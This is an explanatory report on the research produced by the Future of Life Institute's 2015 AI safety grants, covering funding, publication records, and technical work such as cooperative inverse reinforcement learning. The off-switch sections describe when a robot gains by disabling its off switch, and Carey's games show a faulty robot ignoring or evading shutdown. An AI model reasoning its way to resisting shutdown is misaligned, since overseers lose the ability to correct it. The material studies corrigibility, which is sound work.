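# Research produced by the projects funded in the 2015 Future of Life Institute grant round

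## The 37 projects and how their influence can be judged

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, selected 37 teams for grants to study how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial. This was the first competitive grant round devoted to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Several teams worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Others worked on proofs about software, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, labour markets and forecasts of when AI might match human abilities.

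The round followed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, after which the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 applicants competed in this first round, according to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute's announcement of the winners. Musk's contribution to the round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, thought that good proposals would go unfunded at that level, so it added $1,186,000.

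### Where the money went

The awards table in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* lists 32 research projects, one policy centre and four grants for conferences or education. The subject groups below are not FLI's own, and a few projects could fit in more than one.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Lead investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | 5 | $739,689 | Russell, Evans, Ouyang, Christiano, Sotala |
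| Machine learning that copes with failure or attack | 5 | $809,581 | Liang, Dietterich, Ziebart, Li, Rubinstein |
| Proofs and guarantees for software | 4 | $587,563 | Ermon, Platzer, Aiken, Kumar |
| Theory and control of advanced agents | 4 | $595,050 | Fallenstein, Steunebrink, Herd, Weller |
| Systems that explain themselves | 1 | $200,000 | Veloso |
| Ethics, in machines and in AI research | 4 | $800,000 | Rossi, Conitzer, Weld, Wooldridge |
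| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | Cotton-Barratt, Baum, Grace, Selman |
| Economics and markets | 3 | $476,318 | Parkes, Wellman, Webb |
| Liability and weapons | 2 | $253,892 | Roff, Asaro |
| Policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | Bostrom |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | Wallach, Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6,704,830** | |

The awards add up to about $6.7 million. FLI's own totals range from $6.5 million on its web page about the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, to about $7 million in the announcement and $7.1 million in the annual report. The highest figure is close to the combined $7.186 million from Musk, who gave $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, so it may be the amount available rather than the amount awarded. The table lists the amounts FLI recommended to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund made the payments.

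The philosopher Nick Bostrom's policy centre at Oxford received 22 percent of the total in a single award. The research projects were small by comparison, with a median of about $130,000 for up to three years' work. The largest, $342,727, went to the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and the smallest, $20,000, to Kaj Sotala for a study of how machines might learn human-like concepts. Open Philanthropy also noted that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented, perhaps in part because some strong applicants withdrew. Deep learning later became the basis of nearly all leading AI systems, so methods designed for other kinds of system needed more adaptation to influence them.

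Two of the education grants paid for training rather than research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of clear reasoning, received $111,757. It planned to hold a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students on the thinking skills most relevant to alignment, and to stay in touch with them afterwards. The Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) received $88,050, under the name of Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University, for a summer school for exceptionally gifted high school students. It planned to combine classes on AI with classes on cognitive bias and on choosing a career with a large positive impact. The Future of Life Institute's web page lists these plans but no outcome for either. Open Philanthropy later made separate grants to both organisations, which is some sign that a funder found them worth continuing but not evidence of what the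 students went on to do.

### FLI's list of publications

The main record of what the round produced is on the same Future of Life Institute page. It lists 43 publications, ten articles for a wider audience or for online forums, one software release, five courses, and many workshops and talks. FLI titled the list of publications "Selection of Publications", so it did not claim the list was complete.

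The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives 43 as the number of "published, peer-reviewed papers" among its headline figures, and Open Philanthropy repeated that description in 2017. The list does not support that description. Eight of the 43 entries name no journal, conference or workshop. They include three preprints or working papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a technical report by Bostrom, and a paper by Erin Taylor for which FLI gave only a title. Some of these may have been peer-reviewed elsewhere, but the list does not show it.

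One entry, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* by Nivel and colleagues, cannot be a product of the round in any ordinary sense, because it is a Reykjavik University technical report from 2013, two years before FLI chose the winners. The 2016 annual report omits it and lists 42 publications, but its headline still gives the total as 43. The Future of Life Institute's *September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) gives 45. These discrepancies are small, but they make the number of papers a rough indicator even of activity.

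The Future of Life Institute report links almost every paper it lists to a grantee. By those attributions, only 18 of the 37 grantees have a publication on the list. MIRI's project, led by Benja Fallenstein, has six. Of the 19 grantees with none, four held the conference and education grants, which would not be expected to produce papers. The other 15 had research projects, including Paul Christiano's on human oversight and Katja Grace's on forecasting.

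This is partly because the list ends in 2016, about a year after most of the projects began, and many grants ran for three years. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) has a second list of later work, which FLI never merged into the web page. It names works by 15 grantees, three of whom (Alex Aiken, Fuxin Li and Long Ouyang) had nothing on the earlier list. It also adds papers that became well known, such as *The Off-Switch Game* from Russell's group and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang's work on influence functions. The report's text gives a total of 33 academic papers for 2017, but the list has 43 entries, coincidentally the same number as the earlier list. The entries include four manuscripts then under review, one still in preparation, a magazine article, and a few works that FLI had already listed for 2016.

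The remaining 12 research projects have no publication on either list, but this does not show that they failed. The 2016 annual report describes Christiano's work on supervising powerful AI systems and Heather Roff's on meaningful human control of weapons, but lists no papers by either of them.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2017

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the whole round a year and a half into the projects. The assessment was not independent, because Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the round, the programme officer whose judgements the update reports had earlier helped FLI run it, and FLI staff read the text before publication. Open Philanthropy also mostly avoided naming projects, so as not to harm their reputations unfairly, which means readers cannot check the judgements one by one. Even so, the update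 is franker than most funders are about their own grants.

Open Philanthropy sorted the grants roughly as follows:

- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the round.
- Six concerned policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of these would have gone ahead anyway, and it would probably not have wanted to fund them itself.
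- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. These grantees would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects regardless.
- Two were the training grants to CFAR and SPARC.

If these groups do not overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 grants, and the other eight are not rated. Only 13 grants are in the two groups that Open Philanthropy rated most highly. It had little confidence in these judgements because it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

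A different set of projects gives a better idea of what the additional money achieved. About eight of the 37 were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable result for the weakest proposals in a competition, but it relies on the grantees' own accounts after only one year. FLI might also have funded some of the eight without the extra money by reducing the other grants.

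In the most important passage of its assessment, Open Philanthropy said it had become more worried about proposals that nominally address AI safety but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway. FLI had tried to prevent this. In its call for proposals, it excluded research that merely makes AI more capable and warned that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally not be a good candidate for the usual public funders. The dates on the publication list give the worry some support. Five entries come from the main programme of the February 2016 AAAI conference, a large general AI meeting. Most projects had started only about five months earlier, and researchers seldom conceive, finish and publish a study that quickly, so some of this work was probably under way before the grants began.

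Many of the three-year projects also had small budgets of around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Teams with that little money presumably had other funders, who share credit for the results.

Open Philanthropy had given the money mainly to help create a field rather than to produce papers, and it credited the round with some indirect effects. It thought Steinhardt's workshop on reliable machine learning, held at a major conference in 2016, had been useful for building the field. Russell persuaded, or at least urged, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to include language similar to FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals. The NSF had approached him partly because of FLI's open letter of January 2015, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the grants had also played a part. It suspected a similar link to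 a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military research agency, but had no specific evidence.

### A test of influence

Counts of papers and workshops measure a project's activity, not its influence on what other people did afterwards. Three questions help to judge that influence: whether later work used the project's method or only cited it, whether anyone still uses the method in 2025–2026, and whether the project's work would have happened without the grant.

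A later paper uses a result if it would have to change without that result, for example because it runs the algorithm, extends the theorem or adopts the definition. Citation counts give equal weight to papers that only mention the result in a paragraph on related work. The only way to tell these from papers that use it is to read how each one employs its source, which is slower than counting citations.

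Current use can include maintained software, recent papers that apply the method, documented practice at an AI company, or arguments that still appear in negotiations over weapons. Some results will no longer be in use but will still have mattered. A method that shaped research in 2018 and was then replaced by a better one had a real influence that later ended.

The question about the grant is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened if FLI had chosen someone else. Indirect evidence helps a little, such as earlier papers by the same team on the same subject, other funders in the acknowledgements, or a project that only the grant made possible. The answer may also lie between yes and no. A grant may bring a result forward by a year, or persuade an established researcher to take up a subject that then attracts students. If a project would have happened anyway,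 that counts against the grant, but the research may still be excellent.

All of this assumes a link between the grant and the work, and such links vary in strength. A *listed output* is one that FLI lists as a result on its web page about the round. An *acknowledged output* is not on that page, but FLI funding is mentioned in its acknowledgements. *Follow-on work* builds on an output or comes from the same people, but has no stated FLI funding. FLI also attributes to the grants some works that appear only in the 2017 annual report, and these are best identified by that report. Without these distinctions, a $50,000 grant could be wrongly credited with everything a successful researcher did in the following decade.

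A search for later uses will often find nothing. How strongly this suggests that none exist depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a later use exists, and a search would find an existing use 30 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that one exists is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5), or about 41 percent, which is only slightly lower than before. If the search would have found an existing use 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 9 percent.

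The numbers are invented, but some outputs are easier to trace than others. Software with a public code repository and theorems with distinctive names are easy to follow. A workshop that changed what one participant chose to study may leave no written record. Other ideas reappear under new names, or engineers at companies adopt them and publish nothing. For most of the smaller projects, failing to find a successor should therefore lower one's estimate of their influence only modestly.

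### Four concepts behind the technical projects

Tracing a method requires some idea of how it works, and many of the technical projects start from the same few concepts.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a pedestrian detector might be right on 98 percent of daytime photographs and 60 percent of night-time ones. If 95 percent of the test photographs show daylight, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 96 percent. On a night bus where 80 percent of the images are dark, its accuracy drops to about 68 percent. Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the developers would not have seen the problem in the overall test score.

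A **reward function** is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action and so defines what an agent (any system that chooses actions) tries to achieve. A cleaning robot that earns 1 point for each patch of dirt it removes, and no other points, loses nothing by knocking over a vase in its path. Its designer can subtract 20 points for a broken vase, but everything else the designer forgot to mention is still worth zero.

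A **Markov decision process** (MDP) models actions whose consequences are uncertain. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counted for less.

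For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor of three squares with a charger in the right-hand one. Each attempted move loses 1 point and succeeds with probability 0.9; if it fails, the robot stays where it is. Reaching the charger earns 10 points and ends the task. If the robot starts in the middle and always heads right, its expected total V satisfies V = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V, because after a failed move it is still in the middle, where its expected total is V. This gives V ≈ 8.9. The same reasoning gives about 7.8 from the left-hand square. Heading left only loses points, so the best policy is to go right from both squares.

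**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for behaviour that earns high rewards. Suppose a woman can walk to work in 10 minutes along a main road or in 15 minutes through a park, and she always takes the park. If each minute of walking reduces her reward by 1 point and she chooses the route with the higher total reward, the park must be worth at least 5 points to her.

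The example also shows two weaknesses. Values of 6 and 600 points both fit her behaviour, so observation alone cannot identify a single reward function. The inference also fails if she does not know about the main road. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Owain Evans's project raises this second problem with a similar example, that people often plan routes worse than Google Maps does, and also mentions procrastination and impulsive behaviour. Ordinary IRL further assumes that the person is not trying to teach the observer anything, an assumption that Russell's team dropped in its cooperative version.

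## Learning human goals as a cooperative game

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley aimed to turn inverse reinforcement learning into a game between a human and a machine. The proposal on the Future of Life Institute's page had four objectives. Russell's team would build a mathematical framework for comparing a machine's aims with a person's, and develop methods for aligning the two. It would also study how much a person loses when a capable machine has the wrong aims, and the effects of humans and machines both having limited time to think. Most of the project's visible influence came from the first two objectives.

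The project's main listed output, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), introduced the framework of the same name (CIRL). The paper starts from two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). One is that a robot that watches someone every morning can correctly infer that she wants coffee, but if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by giving the robot the fixed aim of earning reward for her and letting it learn what she finds rewarding.

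The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that ordinary IRL treats observed behaviour as an efficient performance of the task. A person making coffee would teach a robot more by being less efficient, because an efficient demonstration never shows where she keeps the spare supplies or what to do if the pot stays too long on the hot plate.

### The formal game

A CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, an MDP with two players and a hidden goal:

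- S is the set of states of the world.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human H and the robot R.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability of the next state s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in it stands for one thing the human might want, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward if she wants that.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters.
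- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though the rules require neither, because the robot can get more reward for both of them when it has a better estimate of θ.

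Before CIRL, Alan Fern and colleagues had studied helpers that do not know the user's goal, in 2014 work on "hidden-goal MDPs". They modelled the human as part of the environment, whereas CIRL models the human as a player who can choose actions for what they will reveal about her goal.

Games in which players share a payoff but hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, with running times that can grow doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier because it reduces to a problem with one decision-maker. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see and, before each move, gives each of them a rule for turning private information into an action. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose agent cannot see the whole state and has to keep probabilities over what it might be.

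In most such games, the private information includes each player's growing history of observations. Here the only private information is θ, so the hidden state has just |S| × |Θ| possible values, and the robot can play optimally while remembering nothing about the past except its current probabilities over θ.

The reduced problem can still be very large. The coordinator's instruction to the human must specify an action for every possible goal θ, so with 3 actions and 10 possible goals there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible instructions at each step. The reduction also assumes that both players follow a strategy they agreed on in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that nobody can program a human to do this, though they thought the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

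### Why a teacher should not simply perform well

In the central example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human moves once and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then moves once and can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own move, she makes two staples and earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that expects efficient demonstrations concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each item, she earns only 1 on her own move, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, about 4 more than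 before.

Making one of each leads to a total of 51, while specialising in paperclips leads to 92θ and specialising in staples to 92(1 − θ), so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An efficient performer would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

This proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best response to a robot that expects one. In practice, experienced users have a reason to violate the assumption that the robot's learning depends on, which is a little awkward for designers.

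To test whether the effect appears in a larger problem, the team simulated a robot on a grid where the reward depended on 3 or 10 features of each location. During the first half of each run, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using a standard IRL algorithm to estimate the reward. One version of the human simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose a path τ that maximised

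φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) counts the features along the path, φ_θ is the feature count the robot would expect from someone with reward parameters θ, and η sets how much reward to sacrifice for clarity. In the team's illustration, the efficient human goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while the instructive one visits both good areas.

The team compared the two on 500 random sets of reward parameters. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its errors, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference in the behaviour they implied. Every comparison had an F statistic above 962 and p < 0.0001, which indicates a consistent difference but doesn't measure its size. The "human" was an algorithm with a good model of the robot's learning method, so the experiment shows what a well-informed teacher could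 gain. It did not test whether ordinary users would teach this way.

A follow-up study varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best when it expected an intermediate level of competence. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different rewards would have led to the same best path, so the human could not signal which one was hers.

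### The off-switch game

The project's other well-known paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), applies the same idea to shutdown. It examines when a robot that can disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it working. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is turned off.

This paper is missing from FLI's web page, but its acknowledgements list FLI alongside Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, a National Science Foundation award and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The CIRL paper also acknowledges FLI and the centre, along with DARPA. Russell had published on IRL since 1998. The grant was therefore one of several sources of support for a line of research that he might well have pursued without it.

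In the game, the robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to the human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A human who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by 4 if it defers than if it acts at once, so it has a reason to leave its off switch alone even without an instruction to respect human authority.

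If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot assigns a probability p of at least one half to the action being good, deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of the chance that acting would be a mistake.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
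|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The result depends on the human's choice providing information about U. If someone presses the button at random, the expected value of deferring is an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it cannot exceed the better of the two.

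For a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she intervened at random.

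A robot sometimes should not let a person switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Making every robot extremely uncertain about what people want is not a solution either, because such a robot cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In the team's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

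"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the switch is the robot's only source of information in the model. If there were other sources, a robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it could elsewhere, and then decide.

### When deference disappears

Much of the later criticism concerns the bottom row of the table. A robot that is 99 percent sure gains almost nothing by asking, and it will act without asking if the human errs even 2 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) contains the same warning about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants. Acting without asking is harmless when the robot's confidence is justified, because the action is then better for the human, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where that confidence is misplaced.

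In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) modeled this worry in a series of small games. MIRI, another of the 2015 grantees, supported his research. An "incorrigible" system is one that resists correction or shutdown. In Carey's games, the robot has a 10 percent chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. One action has a true value of either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. A robot with the error computes that value as 2 or 54. A safe alternative is worth 1.

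The faulty robot always takes the risky action, regardless of what the human recommends or how much it learns about her preferences. In the 5 percent of cases where the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, she loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to her expected total, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, she has no strategy that makes the game worth playing. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot expects a higher payoff from ignoring that too.

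Carey then considered a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey the shutdown command. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation where the human can give the command, the faulty version will do so.

Giving the robot extra reward for accepting shutdown also works poorly. If the extra reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and accomplishes nothing. If it exactly matches the reward the robot gives up by shutting down, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

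As Carey explained, none of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot has the correct probabilities over the human's preferences. A robot with a faulty reward function or prior does not. The disagreement is about how reassuring the theorem is, given that assumption. Hadfield-Menell's team had already listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarizes Carey's paper in milder terms than the paper itself uses, presenting the problem as one of specifying the robot's uncertainty appropriately.

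One possible reply is to have the robot check its model. Under a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues in Russell's group, the robot would obey the human for a trial period and keep obeying if its model predicted her choices badly. Carey answered with the example of a robot whose software cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. Its predictions would match her choices every time during the trial, and it would then choose the bad action.

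He suggested attaching a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, to a robot with no incentive to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. His conclusion seems right. Uncertainty about goals removes one common reason to resist shutdown, but designers cannot rely on it as the last safeguard, because the errors that make shutdown necessary can also remove the uncertainty.

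The model has a related weakness even when nobody makes a programming error. The original game assumes that the human knows what the action is worth, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) each player sees only part of the situation. A perfectly rational human who lacks some evidence will still sometimes be wrong, which has the same effect as carelessness in the calculation above. If the robot has seen a test result that makes it 95 percent sure that the action is good, and the human would choose wrongly 10 percent of the time without that result, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 8.5.

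### The designer's reward function as evidence

The team next made robots less certain about the reward function, which engineers usually write and robots follow literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind. FLI's web page does not list this paper among the round's results.

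In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function gives no meaningful value for lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the function literally, it may drive straight in. It could instead reason that Alice tested the function only where there was no lava, so she would have seen the same good behaviour whether or not she minded lava.

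The formal assumption is that designers tend to pick reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w* stands for the true reward weights, w̃ for the ones Alice wrote and M̃ for the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃])

where β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large problems. One approximation has the robot work out how it would behave in training under w̃, pretend that it has watched an expert behave that way β times, and run ordinary IRL on those imaginary demonstrations.

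The uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 2 points, and the robot assigns a 1 percent probability to reward functions on which crossing lava loses 100 points. The expected loss is only 1 point, so a robot that maximises the average reward would take the shortcut. One that plans for the worst plausible reward function would go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with such risk-averse planning, and in simulated grids the combination did substantially better than taking the reward literally.

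The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training started to disagree. The robot went to a target on which both agreed, while the literal robot followed whichever sensor the reward function used. These behaviors respond directly to distribution shift, but a robot that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will also avoid harmless and useful things. The method does not answer Carey's objection either, because the code that performs the inference could also contain a sign error.

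*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks the designer to choose between reward functions instead of relying on one finished reward function. The system picks the comparisons that should reveal most about the true reward function. It uses the earlier method, inverse reward design, as a component to update its estimate of the true reward function after every answer. It substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

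### Computation, and assistance games since 2018

The second half of Russell's proposal concerned computational limits. An observer who ignores human limits will draw absurd conclusions about what people want. In an example from the project summary on the Future of Life Institute's page, the fact that nobody has cured cancer is not evidence that people don't care about it. A machine also has to decide when further thought is worth the delay. Russell planned to use metareasoning, which treats computation as a choice with benefits and drawbacks, and bounded optimality, which means finding the best program that a particular machine can run.

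This half produced less, at least according to FLI's list. Aijun Bai and Russell published a paper on abstractions in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that samples possible futures. Abstractions treat similar states or actions as one, which leaves fewer futures to search. The other listed paper, by Liu and colleagues, is about robots that infer a human partner's goal and belongs with the first half. Judging by their titles, neither paper gives a general account of how limited computation affects alignment. Russell, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths also taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016.

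Computation was nevertheless a main obstacle to using CIRL. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the need for the coordinator to consider an exponential number of instructions. They simplified the calculation without losing optimality by using the fact that the human has full information, and they no longer had to assume that she is rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the human still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. Even so, most research on these games, now usually called assistance games, used ten or fewer possible goals.

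*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, went far beyond that. Its assistant helps someone build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each block that brings the building closer to the plan earns both players a point, and each mistake loses them one.

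A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting by using a neural network to predict the human's next actions and the likely rewards, and a tree search like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero to choose a move based on those predictions.

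The researchers tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human on houses that the assistant had not seen in training. Working alone, the simulated human used about 200 building actions and completed 71 percent of the house. With AssistanceZero, it used 158 actions and 80 percent of the house was completed, with the assistant building 27 percent. The best version of the standard algorithm built 7 percent.

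Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

This counts as using CIRL, because the method would have to change without CIRL's shared reward and hidden goal. But the original theory's account of how a person ought to teach the assistant has a smaller role. Laidlaw and colleagues did not calculate this, because they trained the assistant against a fixed model of human behaviour. They regard an accurate human model as essential, so a version of Carey's objection applies to their method, since an assistant with a poor model of people may perform badly when working with them.

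*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the work on teaching. It proves that ordinary inference can limit how confident a robot becomes in a person's real goal. Suppose that goal has one best first move, while another goal has two equally good ones, including that same move. If the robot starts at 50 percent for each goal and sees a perfectly rational person make the shared move, its confidence in the real goal can only rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. The paper links this limit to incorrigibility. In its alternative, the person chooses actions to teach and the robot interprets them accordingly, looking one step ahead. Under certain conditions, this recovers an optimal solution of the full game.

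Developers of large language models do not appear to train them as players in assistance games. They still mainly train models on human judgements of the models' answers. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes this as the predominant approach, and the survey of alignment methods in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) starts with it and moves on to its variants and successors. A company could be using assistance games without saying so publicly, but if they had replaced the standard method, there would probably be more public evidence of it.

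Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games would in principle be better than training on human ratings. People can give high ratings to convincing falsehoods, and a model trained to produce one highly rated reply has little reason to ask what the user meant. An assistance game rewards the system for achieving the user's real goal, so asking a clarifying question can be worthwhile. Their plan for training language models this way is only a proposal. In a coding task, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass, but it is much less clear what the hidden goal would be in an open-ended conversation.

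## Inferring preferences from people who reason badly

The machines in Russell's games need a good model of how people choose. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, received $227,212 to improve that model. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats human mistakes as random slips, which cancel out over many observations, but systematic mistakes do not. A man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop makes the same regrettable choice each time. A program that allows only for random slips could predict his behaviour very well, but it would wrongly become more and more confident that he values smoking.

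The project's main listed output, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), models a person who can be ignorant, tempted and careless, and infers her preferences from her actions. The paper acknowledges FLI, DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research. According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a conference accepted the paper in autumn 2015, so this work too probably began before the grant.

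### A model of ignorance and temptation

The carelessness in the model comes from a noisy-choice rule, also known as softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality. The probability that the person chooses action a in state s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a))

where EU is the action's expected utility (utility plays the same part here as reward) and α sets how reliably she picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by 1 point, she picks it 73 percent of the time at α = 1 and 95 percent of the time at α = 3.

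Temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, a standard psychological model of impatience. It divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind. The expected utility of an action becomes

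EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. A *naive* person assumes that her future self will weigh the options exactly as she does now. A *sophisticated* person knows that her future self will be as impatient as she is today, and plans around it.

The person can also be wrong about the world. She assigns probabilities to facts such as whether a restaurant is open, and updates them by Bayes' rule when she sees something new.

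Evans and colleagues illustrated the model with two women looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way, although an identical one was closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but avoids the temptation by taking a longer route to the café.

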